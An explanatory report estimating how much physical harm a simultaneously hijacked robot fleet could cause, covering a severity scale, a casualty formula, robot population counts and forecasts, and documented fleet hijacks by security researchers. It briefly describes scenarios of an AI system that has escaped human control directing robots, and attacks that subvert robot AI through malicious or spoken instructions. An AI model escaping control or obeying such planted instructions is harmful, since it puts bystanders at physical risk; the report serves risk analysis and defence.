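# How much physical harm could a simultaneously hijacked robot fleet cause?

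## What would count as a catastrophe, and what decides how bad it gets?

Most newer robots have a network connection, and robots of one make generally run the same software, so a person or an AI system that finds a weakness in one unit may gain control of thousands at about the same time. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the US policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They also think that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. In their worst scenarios, a hostile state or an AI system that has escaped human control directs large numbers of robots, but they do not estimate how many people would die.

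Estimating the harm requires a scale of severity, the factors that determine it, and a unit to count. The unit here is the fleet, meaning all the robots an attacker can reach through one flaw, one account or one update channel, whoever owns them. Three delivery robots in a hospital and three hundred in a warehouse belong to the same fleet if their maker runs them all from the same servers.

### Robots that fail together

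Robots differ greatly in how much they could harm a bystander. An industrial arm is a jointed machine that welds, lifts or packs. It is strong and fast, but it is fixed to the factory floor, so it cannot follow anyone, and many factories fence it off. Even so, a woman died at an Alabama plant when an industrial robot restarted, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a review of robot security by a company that tests it. Mobile warehouse and service robots run on wheels and carry shelves, parcels, meals or cleaning gear through buildings where people walk.

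Humanoids have a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, so that they can use rooms and tools made for people. In *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) stress that they work outside secured facilities, in hospitals and public venues as well as factories, where anyone can walk up to them. Home robots, such as vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, are mostly small and do a single job, but they work a few feet from their owners. Vermeer and colleagues also count self-driving cars and drones as robots. Cars appear below only as a comparison, because their fleet failures are the best studied.

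The most obvious reason robots of the same make fail together is that they run the same software. Surve and colleagues describe humanoids as depending on ordinary operating systems such as Linux and on ROS, widely used software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, planning programs and motors. A programming error in any of this software is present in every robot running the same version. Several makers build on ROS, so an error there could affect more than one brand.

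Many robots can also share the same keys or passwords. IOActive and the robot security firm Alias Robotics tested a robot lawnmower and found that every mower of that make held the same login details for the maker's server. Starting from one mower, the testers found 267 connected machines and confirmed that they could command any of them.

A maker's server that exchanges messages with every unit, as the mowers' server does, is a single place from which someone could direct them all. So is the channel for over-the-air updates, the new software that a maker sends to its robots through a network. A maker can use this channel to repair a flaw in thousands of machines overnight, and whoever controls it can replace the software on all of them. On two of the three products, the testers found update protections too weak to prevent this.

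A newer way to hijack a fleet is through the AI models that turn camera images and spoken requests into movement. If ten thousand robots use the same trained model, an input that misleads one will tend to mislead the rest. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that attackers may be able to subvert future robots by sending malicious instructions to the AI that controls them, without planting malicious code.

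IOActive reports 38 flaws of this sort across the three products. An AI agent found them under human guidance, starting with only each product's name and access to the machine. In 2017 the company had found nearly 50 in more than a dozen robots, and the basic protections it recommended then were still missing from all three machines nine years later. Three products are a small sample, and both firms make their money from robot security. Still, the flaws were elementary, so other makers have probably made the same mistakes.

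Makers' defences differ, however. Surve and colleagues scored three humanoids' defences against known kinds of attack, and the results ran from 39.9% to 79.5%. They knew of no major public attack on a humanoid. A weakness in one make may not exist in another, so totals in the "millions" should be treated with care. Vermeer and colleagues reach their totals by adding up cars, drones and mobile robots from many manufacturers, and no single flaw is likely to affect all of those. An attacker who wanted to hijack them all would need many separate break-ins at once, which would be much harder, though perhaps less so for a very capable AI. The natural unit to count is one make, or the group of makes that depend on one supplier.

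### A scale for the harm

The word "catastrophe" covers an enormous range of harm. Wharton's *SB 53*, a guide for developers, calls California's September 2025 law of that name the first US statute focused squarely on AI safety. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" starts at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Scholars of global risk use nearly the same phrase for events hundreds of thousands of times larger. A five-step scale can separate these levels of harm for a hijacked fleet.

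| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Local accident | Fewer than about a thousand deaths |
| Mass-casualty event | About a thousand deaths or more |
| Global catastrophe | About ten million deaths or more |
| Civilization-scale harm | The world's economy and institutions might not recover |
| Extinction | No human beings survive |

Casualties are counted across the whole hijack. Because a fleet is scattered, a thousand deaths might come as one death in each of a thousand towns. That would still be a mass-casualty event, even though each death would look like an ordinary accident to the local police.

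The line at a thousand follows government practice. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*, a public list of the emergencies the country plans for, sorts them into five levels of impact. The lowest starts at one death, the fourth covers 201 to 1,000, and the top level, "catastrophic", covers anything above 1,000. The 2023 edition used the same bands. These are bands for a country of about 70 million people, and a thousand deaths spread across the world would weigh less on any one country, but they do show the death toll above which a national government makes no further distinctions.

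There are two competing conventions for the next threshold, global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) set it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the book. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, set it much higher, at "the deaths of approximately a tenth of the world's population" or something of comparable impact, as quoted by Gizmodo. With a little over eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths, about eighty times the older figure.

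*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) collects estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 17 to 100 million people, or between 1% and 5% of humanity. That meets the first definition of a global catastrophe but falls well short of the second. The Justinian plague of 541–542 would meet both, since it may have killed as many as 17% of the people then alive, according to Gizmodo. The lower threshold is better for testing a claim about robots because it is easier to meet, and a fleet that could not kill ten million people could not kill 800 million either.

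Civilization-scale harm, unlike the other categories, has no death threshold. A 2022 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The table uses a stricter test, which depends on whether recovery is possible and is closer to what ÓhÉigeartaigh describes as irrecoverable collapse short of full extinction. Mass deaths and collapse need not occur together. The world's institutions survived the 1918 influenza, and a failure of power and food supplies could conceivably do lasting damage to the economy before deaths reached a similar number.

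Extinction is the easiest level of catastrophe to define, but it is also the hardest to cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a cause would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children.

The thresholds are very unevenly spaced. The gap between a thousand deaths and ten million is a factor of ten thousand, so an event that killed 100,000 people, worse than almost any industrial disaster, would still count only as a mass-casualty event.

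### The arithmetic of direct deaths

Direct harm means injury and death from the robots' own movements: a blow, a crush, a collision, a dropped load. The number of direct deaths, D, is the product of four factors:

D = N × c × e × k

- N is the size of the fleet that shares the flaw. If all of one maker's mowers answer to one server, N includes every one of them, and it leaves out a rival's mowers that have their own server and keys.
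- c is the share of that fleet that the attacker actually takes over. Robots that are switched off, out of network range or on a software version without the flaw bring c down.
- e is the share of the captured robots that are exposed, meaning powered, able to move and close enough to people to hurt them. A warehouse robot in a locked and empty building at night is under the attacker's control and is not exposed.
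- k is the average number of deaths per exposed robot within the harm window, the time between the hijack and the moment the robots stop or someone stops them. If a hundred exposed robots killed one person between them before their owners cut the power, k would be 0.01.

The formula is true by definition. It multiplies the size of the fleet by the share of robots captured, the share of captured robots that are exposed, and the deaths per exposed robot, so the result is always the number of deaths. All the uncertainty is in the values, and a change that raises one can lower another. Putting robots to work in a busy place raises e, but it also means more people can reach an emergency stop, the control that halts a robot immediately, which shortens the harm window and lowers k.

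The value of k also depends on circumstances, not just on the machine. It would fall if people learned within minutes to shut doors against the robots, or if robots crowded around the same few people, since each person can be killed only once. It might rise if a capable AI coordinated the robots instead of leaving each to flail on its own.

Because the factors multiply, a large N alone also doesn't determine the death toll. For a hypothetical fleet of one million robots to cause a thousand deaths, the product of the other three factors would have to be 0.001, or one death per thousand robots. To cause ten million deaths, the product would have to be 10. Since c and e are shares and cannot exceed one, k would then have to be at least 10. Even if the attacker captured the whole fleet and every robot stood next to a crowd, each would have to kill ten people on average. If some robots were charging,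 broken or alone, the exposed ones would have to kill more than ten each on average. If the fleet were ten times larger, the required product would be a tenth as large.

So the kind of robot can matter more than the number. Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hacked Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, is "much less capable of causing harm" than a hacked humanoid. They conclude that, generally, losing control of a machine built for one task is less dangerous than losing control of one that can do many. In the formula, a household robot could have an e near its maximum and a k near zero. A fenced industrial arm has the opposite profile, with great force but few people in reach. Robots are more troubling when they are numerous, often among people and strong enough to kill them. Humanoids attract attention because their makers hope to sell machines that would have all three traits.

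### Harm at a distance

This formula does not cover indirect harm, meaning the injury and death that follow from the loss of roads, power, care or other services. Someone who dies because stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance may never have been near a robot, so neither e nor k describes what happened. The number of robots is also a poor guide to indirect harm, since a few that stop in an awkward place could cause more of it than thousands that stop elsewhere. The harm can keep growing long after the last robot has stopped.

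Official planners keep the two apart for similar reasons. In its 2025 register, the UK Government scores deaths directly attributable to an emergency under human welfare, and scores disruption to transport, healthcare, food, water and energy separately. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) warns that a national power failure could set off a "domino effect" across water, communications and transport, and the 2026 register draws on the voltage surge that blacked out much of Spain and Portugal in 2025. The government also raised water supply failure to its catastrophic level in the 2026 edition, because further analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services than it had expected, rather than to a new direct cause of death.

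Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over much of the work of repairing and restoring services, people trained to do it might be scarce after a large attack. Staff at a hospital or warehouse would respond to a hijack by switching off its robots, and the more it relied on them, the more it would lose. Switching off a whole fleet would stop the direct deaths, but indirect deaths would follow in places that could no longer manage without robots.

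## How many robots are there, and how many are forecast?

The size of the fleet, N in the formula for direct deaths, is hard to look up because few makers publish how many of their robots are in use, and nobody keeps a public register of which robots share software. An industry association publishes totals for each kind of robot, and market researchers estimate each maker's share of some kinds. Together these give a rough size for the largest fleet. Most of the figures are for shipments (robots delivered in a period), and only a few are for the installed base (robots in use at a given date).

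### Robots in use today

Industrial robots are the best counted. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, has compiled statistics for three decades. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, five million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories added over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. China's factories already had around 2 million in use, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), which used the previous year's data.

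Professional service robots carry goods, guide visitors or clean floors for a business. Makers shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, according to an IFR statement published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half, 117,500, were for transport and logistics. The IFR doesn't give the total number of professional service robots in use. It would be roughly a million if the robots last about five years, but that lifespan is an assumption because nobody seems to measure it.

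Home robots far outnumber all other robots. The same statement reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. It does not separate vacuum cleaners from lawnmowers, though IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) found that 97% of the consumer robots sold in 2024 were for domestic tasks and only 536 robots were for care at home. If home robots last about four years, which is again an assumption, roughly 100 million would be in use.

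These service-robot figures are uncertain because they come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and the IFR does not scale the results up to the whole industry. The IFR strongly discourages comparing reports from different years, which can be inconsistent. Growth of 37% to 34.2 million consumer robots implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the report published a year earlier gave 20.1 million. The installed-base estimates above could easily be off by half.

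Humanoids are a tiny part of the total. Counterpoint Research (2025), a market research firm, counted about 16,000 installed during 2025. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian news report, cites the same firm's count of more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026. The growth rate in CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) suggests that perhaps 3,000 more date from 2024. If none has broken down or gone into storage, that makes about 57,000 humanoids by the end of September 2026, fewer than the number of home robots shops sold on an average day in 2025.

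### Why the humanoid counts disagree

At least five organisations have published counts for the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. The lowest is from Smart Analytics Global, a research firm, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports it in detail. Counterpoint Research (2026) has the second-lowest count, and IDC, a larger market research company, has the third-lowest. Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives IDC's figures for the leading makers.

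Two Chinese industry bodies give even higher counts, though they include only robots from China. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counts over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 counts over 40,000, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

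| Who counted | Total, January to June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 (China only) | not given | not given | not given |
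| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 (China only) | not given | not given | not given |

AgiBot, of Shanghai, and Unitree, best known for its four-legged robots, are the two largest makers. The three research firms differ by about 1,300 robots on AgiBot and about 2,000 on Unitree. IDC has the lowest combined figure for the two, but it counts around twice as many robots from all other makers as the other firms do (last column, calculated by subtraction). The firms therefore disagree mostly about which small makers, and which of their products, to include.

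Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap between the counts. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) includes humanoids on wheels, which it expects to grow faster than any other category. IDC also records the first sales of small, cheap humanoids to households. Counterpoint includes at least some wheeled models too, so wheels alone can't explain the gap. Some firms may also leave out robots that a maker builds for trials or its own use, as the bank Morgan Stanley does in its forecasts for China. Tao and Zhang give no definition for the count of over 40,000. A body that promotes an industry has some reason to count generously, so the three research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is safer to use until that body publishes its counting rules.

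Height makes an even larger difference. The IFR found that makers sold only about 7,000 humanoids in 2025, less than half of Counterpoint's figure. It counts only full-size machines, taller than 140 centimetres, and excludes consumer and military models, but it includes robots without legs, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). CGTN reports that, by IDC's count, the market leader, AgiBot, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, and three-quarters of them were not full-size. Most of these totals count a child-sized robot the same as an adult-sized one, which matters when estimating harm.

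### Where the humanoids are

Most humanoids are in China. Chinese buyers took about 78% of shipments in the first half of 2026 by IDC's count and more than 85% by Smart Analytics Global's. Chinese makers supplied at least 95% by either count. New US rules will probably keep most humanoids in China for a while. TechRepublic reports that the rules generally stop new foreign-made advanced robots from getting the radio approval they need for sale in the United States, though models that already have approval can stay on the market. The American and Chinese humanoid fleets may therefore come from different makers, which would make a single flaw less likely to affect both.

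Most of the robots are in places where few members of the public could meet them. Laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took about 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025, according to Koetsier's account of the IDC data. These "data centres" are sites where robots practise tasks to produce training data for AI models. Counterpoint similarly puts the share going to entertainment, research and data production at over 60%. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. This conflicts with the other figures unless its "commercial" category includes stage shows and data collection, which seems likely.

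Factories have fewer humanoids than the publicity suggests. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were each still testing fewer than a hundred humanoids, and often fewer than ten. She also said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were doing no productive work. By Counterpoint's count, 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 (roughly 2,900) went to manufacturing and 5% (about 1,100) went to warehousing and logistics.

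The number of robots in public places is growing quickly. Another 19% of Counterpoint's total, around 4,200 robots, went into service and guidance, which includes shops. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that more than 300 AgiBot robots have worked at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China, since late September 2026, and that 100 serve as shopping guides in ASDA stores. The shop robots are half-size and work more than ten hours a day. Infox.ru reports a forecast that the theme park's owner, Chimelong, could have close to 1,000 AgiBot robots across its parks by the end of the year. Robots in such places are close to people for most of their working hours, so they raise the exposed share of a fleet, e, much more than the same number in a laboratory would.

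Homes have hardly any humanoids yet. IDC recorded the first real sales to households in 2026, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). These were small, low-cost models that people bought online for children's education or companionship. Counterpoint mentions one such model, NOETIX's Bumi, which is priced below $1,600. Smart Analytics Global does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years.

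### The largest fleet behind one flaw

No known flaw affects every make, so the count starts with one maker's humanoids. Multiplying Counterpoint's published market shares for 2025, the first half of 2026 and the third quarter by the totals gives an approximate fleet for each leading maker.

| Maker | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,100 | 9,700 | 4,600 | 19,400 |
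| Unitree | 4,300 | 7,000 | 4,200 | 15,500 |
| UBTECH | 800 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 5,000 |

The largest humanoid fleet therefore has about 20,000 robots, and the one-million-robot fleet in the earlier example is about 50 times as large. AgiBot and Unitree together have about 35,000 robots, roughly two-thirds of all the humanoids Counterpoint has counted since the start of 2025.

Their lead has narrowed quickly. The pair had about three-quarters of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to both Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global, though only about 55% by IDC's wider count. Counterpoint's figure for them fell to about 55% in the third quarter. AgiBot's output barely changed from its quarterly average earlier in the year, and most of the growth came from other makers, especially UBTECH, whose market share rose from about 4% to almost 20%. Total shipments can keep growing while the largest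 fleet's share of them shrinks, which would reduce the proportion of new robots exposed to a flaw shared across that fleet.

A single flaw could expose fewer robots than these totals. AgiBot sells full-size, half-size and wheeled humanoids, and a flaw in one line's software may be absent from the others. Some robots may also be offline, and an attacker can't reach those. Berg Insight, a firm that studies connected devices, counted only 5,000 mobile-network subscriptions for humanoids in 2025, according to I-Connect007. Presumably most of the other humanoids went online through a building's own network or not at all.

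A hijacked fleet could also be larger, because Unitree's four-legged robots may share software with its humanoids. I-Connect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reports that the four-legged robots brought in more revenue than the humanoids until 2025. Rental could also widen an attack. Counterpoint expects dedicated platforms to manage and maintain leased robots, and AgiBot's SHAREBOT already offers robots as a service. If a platform like this can send commands to robots of several makes, an attacker with one stolen account could reach all of them.

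Other kinds of robot have much larger fleets. The IFR does not publish its figures by maker, but a company with a tenth of the home robots in use would have about 10 million, five hundred times as many as AgiBot has humanoids. A single set of login details might give access to all of them, as with the lawnmowers that IOActive tested. A company with a tenth of the world's industrial robots would have half a million, but these differ greatly in age and type, so a single flaw would probably affect only some of them. At present, the largest fleets consist of small household machines, while robots built to work freely among people number in the tens of thousands.

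### Forecasts to 2030

Forecasts for industrial robots are modest and probably sound. The IFR expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year. Forecasts for humanoids are more dramatic and probably less reliable. The table gives annual humanoid shipments, worldwide unless China is named.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | 50,000 | 446,000 | none |
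| Smart Analytics Global | nearly 60,000 | 500,000 | none |
| Counterpoint Research | over 50,000 | none | none |
| IDC | none | over 750,000 | none |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million | none |
| Berg Insight | 16,000 | none | 26 million |

IDC raised its forecast for 2030 shipments from 510,000 in April 2026, which was close to Smart Analytics Global's number, to over 750,000 by September, as TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports. Even the lower forecasts require shipments to rise more than eightfold in four years, or at least 70% a year.

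The argument for expecting such growth is that it would be slower than recent growth. IDC counted more than five times as many shipments in the first half of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier, and the average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000. IDC also expected several leading makers to be able to build tens of thousands of robots a year by 2026, so a shortage of factories is unlikely to limit sales.

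Demand is the weak point in the forecasts. Most humanoids so far have gone to laboratories, schools, shows and state-backed data centres, which will need only a limited number. To reach half a million a year, makers would have to sell to factories, warehouses and shops that expect a robot to earn its cost. The IFR still sees no strong business case for humanoids in industry, and it cites high training and maintenance costs and unsettled safety standards. In its review of 2025, Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would make up 72% of installations in 2027. The closest matching categories in its data made up 18% of installations in the first half of 2026.

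### How good are the forecasters?

Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley expected 14,000 humanoid robots to be shipped in China that year. It then doubled its forecast to 28,000, and by the end of June had raised it to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. The research firm TrendForce expected China's output to rise 94% in 2026, but IDC reports that shipments in China rose 426% in the first half.

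Berg Insight's figure of 16,000 humanoids for 2026 is weak evidence of a bad forecast, even though it looks like the worst miss of all because makers had shipped that many well before the middle of the year. The year may be a misprint. Berg gives average growth of 63.7% a year up to 26 million in 2040, which works only if 16,000 is the figure for 2025. It would then match Counterpoint's count for 2025 exactly. Berg's report also concentrates on companies that develop full-size humanoids, so it may count fewer kinds of robot than the others.

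Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026 may turn out too high. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 in the first nine months, so makers would have to ship more in the last quarter than in the first three combined. By the Committee of 100's count, though, 90,000 would be quite reachable, so whether the forecast proves right may depend on the definition used.

Company targets have a mixed record. Elon Musk told Tesla's staff in March 2025 that the company hoped to make about 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. Counterpoint estimates that Tesla accounted for nearly 5% of 2025 installations, or fewer than 800 robots. UBTECH, by contrast, raised its 2026 target for one series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. Deliveries are a better guide to N than company targets, especially Musk's.

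The firms that publish these forecasts also sell research to the industry, which gives them a reason to be optimistic, but over the past year their forecasts were too low. One bank's forecast was off by a factor of three within a single year, so the range for 2030 should extend to at least three times higher and three times lower than the current forecasts.

### What the forecasts imply for fleet size

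If shipments grow steadily between the 2026 and 2030 figures, total shipments by the end of 2030 would be about 1.1 million humanoids on Smart Analytics Global's forecast and about 2.4 million on Bank of America's. Few would have worn out by then. The largest maker had 43% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and 29% in the third quarter. If its share stays within that range, the largest humanoid fleet in 2030 would have between 300,000 and a million robots. The worked example's fleet of a million robots therefore requires both the highest forecast and a maker that keeps a share near 43%.

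Forecasts beyond 2030 are little more than extended growth curves. Berg forecasts shipments of 26 million a year in 2040 and 50.6 million mobile subscriptions for humanoids. Far more humanoids would then be reachable over a network than today. A maker with 30% of those connected robots would have a fleet of about 15 million.

In the best-known long-range forecast, published in 2025, Morgan Stanley projected about a billion humanoids in use by 2050. To get there from Berg's 2040 level, manufacturers would have to build an average of more than 90 million a year throughout the 2040s, even if none wore out. That is roughly the number of cars and trucks the world now builds each year. There is no good evidence yet that people will want that many humanoids. If they did, a maker with only 5% of the market would have 50 million robots in its fleet.

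## What have fleet-wide hijacks and failures done so far?

Outsiders have already gained control of several robot fleets, and two fleets of driverless taxis have stalled without an attack. Security researchers carried out nearly all the known hijacks to show they were possible, then told the maker or the public. They injured nobody, though in some cases they could reach thousands of robots.

The size of a hijack is easy to overstate if the count includes robots that an outsider could see on a network but not command, or could command but never moved. Researchers have often seen thousands of machines on a manufacturer's servers but moved only one or two.

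### Household robots

Software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to Fortune (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, which then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw up floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

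It is less clear how many of the vacuums he moved. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, a Verge article about a later case, Hollister (2026) writes that thousands began following Azdoufal's commands. The abilities Fortune lists are all forms of spying. The Romo case matters mainly as evidence about access, because one person who wasn't looking for a flaw reached vacuums in homes in 24 countries.

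DJI says it found the fault itself during a routine review in late January 2026, and that two researchers reported it later. The drone news site DroneDJ (2026) says the fault also affected some of DJI's power stations, which are large portable batteries. A flaw in a company's servers can therefore affect any of its other connected products as well as its robots.

DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem before the repair was complete. Shortly afterwards, Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting in live, including the journalist's own review unit (DroneXL, 2026). A maker that made the same mistake during a hostile takeover might announce that its robots were safe while an attacker still controlled many of them.

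A much larger fleet was open to a similar attack. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the credentials from one Shark vacuum could be used to command others served by the same regional cloud servers. The researcher, known as tokay0, tested this on two vacuums he had bought. He also monitored one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those vacuums sent a reply linked to the command feature, according to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), a round-up of that week's security news. He did not hack those machines, so nobody knows how many would have run his commands. If all of them had, the hijacked fleet would have been about 35 times as large as the biggest humanoid fleet.

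Shark's maker closed the flaw by 20 July, about four months after the researcher reported it. The company made the change on its own servers, so owners did not have to install anything. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

Researchers found 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, a robot lawnmower maker, and some of them let a stranger take control of a mower, according to Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*. An attacker could also have obtained the details of about 337,000 customer accounts, though the number of mowers an attacker could have driven may be quite different.

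A remote hacker made Ecovacs vacuums broadcast obscenities and racial slurs, according to *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats. The company mentions no injuries, but the incident is the clearest sign that some people will abuse this kind of access to household robots.

### The mower that drove onto a reporter

In May 2026 Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, showed that anyone with access to one Yarbo yard robot had access to them all, because every unit had the same password and the maker had built in remote access for support. He was tracking more than 11,000 of the robots worldwide, including about 5,400 in the United States and Europe. The $5,000 robot weighs about 200 pounds (90 kilograms), moves on tank treads, and takes attachments for trimming, clearing snow, or mowing with blades.

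Hollister, a journalist, watched by video as Makris took over a Yarbo mowing a field in upstate New York and steered it with an on-screen joystick. Hollister then visited addresses the robots had exposed, and an owner confirmed that the location, email address and Wi-Fi passwords were real. These checks make the evidence stronger than in most cases.

For the last test, Hollister lay down in front of a Yarbo at the home of an owner who had agreed to the test. The blades were not spinning, and the machine ran in reverse so that its treads would reach him first. Makris, nearly 6,000 miles away, drove it up onto his chest. About half its weight pinned Hollister to the ground before Makris backed it off. No safety feature stopped the machine. The result might differ if the mower were driving forwards and its sensors cover that direction better.

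Makris also told Hollister that a hacker could remotely release the emergency stop after someone had pressed it. Hollister does not describe a test of this. If Makris is right, pressing the button would gain only a few seconds, and the hacker could keep causing harm until someone cut the power or the connection.

Makris said he could do whatever he wanted "with all the bots", but he drove them one at a time. Anyone who can send one simple command to each of 11,000 mowers can probably send it to all of them within minutes. Steering them into people is much harder. Makris steered by watching a camera picture and moving a joystick, so doing the same everywhere at once would take thousands of drivers, or software that could recognise people and pursue them. Without either, most of the mowers would drive blindly, and the deaths per exposed robot, k, would be much lower than a test with one skilled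 driver suggests.

Yarbo first denied the problem. Its customer support described the remote access as a safe feature for diagnosing faults, and the company said the robots remained secure and under their owners' exclusive control. Makris could find no security contact at the firm, so he published his findings without giving it time to fix the flaws, which security researchers generally avoid doing.

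Yarbo responded quickly after the findings were published. In a statement, Yarbo (2026) accepted that the core findings were accurate, and its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann apologised. The company had by then temporarily disabled the remote connections and reset the shared passwords. It also promised separate credentials for each robot, so that one compromised machine could no longer endanger the whole fleet. Owners who had taken their robots offline would need to reconnect them to receive the update. Yarbo later planned to remove the remote access completely and let customers choose whether to install it (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*).

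Yarbo cut off the route within days of accepting that it was dangerous, and did so because Makris had made it public. A hostile hijacker would have kept quiet, and the company would probably have learned of the flaw from the first injuries.

### Humanoids and robot dogs

In September 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre had already disclosed a flaw in much more capable robots. It let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of several Unitree models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. The magazine knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

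Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found identical keys in every G1, H1 and R1 humanoid, which gave the models the same weakness. The flaw also applied to the two four-legged models, so the vulnerable fleet included Unitree's robot dogs. The estimate of 15,500 humanoids was therefore too low for N here, perhaps by a wide margin.

The researchers also warned that an attack using the flaw could spread by itself. An infected robot could find and take over other Unitree robots nearby, which could then infect more. The researchers did not release anything that does this, and their published demonstration only makes a robot restart.

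Bluetooth's short range would limit such an outbreak. It could spread through a laboratory, trade fair or rental depot, where many robots stand close together, but it would then stop until somebody carried or walked an infected robot to a new place. A fleet scattered across many cities would be hard to hijack all at once this way, though an attacker could infect robots over months and give the harmful command later.

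Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the pair went public, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes. Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2 and ignored his attempts to warn them.

Unitree shipped a second, similar flaw within a year, but it handled this one much better. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published a new way to take over the G1 from Bluetooth range. Unitree had already closed part of the route on its servers in July, and it paid him $6,700 in rewards. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) noted that nobody had yet verified which software versions were safe. Unitree released another update on 1 September that blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., but Laflamme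 has not checked it. He believes his attack could also spread from robot to robot, and he tested this on two G1s in one room.

A third group, the Singapore- and Shanghai-based security research firm DARKNAVY, found an attack that isn't limited by distance. It combined a weakness in the humanoid's AI with one in Unitree's cloud service. *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu's summary of a conference talk, describes this as a path to complete control over any Unitree robot connected to the internet. If that is right, the share of the fleet the attacker controls, c, would depend mainly on how many robots were online. However, the firm's public demonstrations involved only one or two robots at a time.

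The closest thing on record to a deliberate attack on a person by a hijacked humanoid is a demonstration at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai. DARKNAVY's researchers took over a Unitree humanoid with a spoken command. It walked forward and struck a mannequin, according to Villpress' *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. They then used the captured robot to reach another one nearby. Recorded Future adds that this kind of attack could spread even to robots not in active use.

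The same team later made a robot throw punches at a test dummy when it heard a code word, according to heise online's *39C3*, a report from a hacker congress in Germany. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration the team gave for a journalist at Yicai, a Chinese business news service. After about a minute, the humanoid stopped responding to its controller, then rushed towards the journalist swinging its fist.

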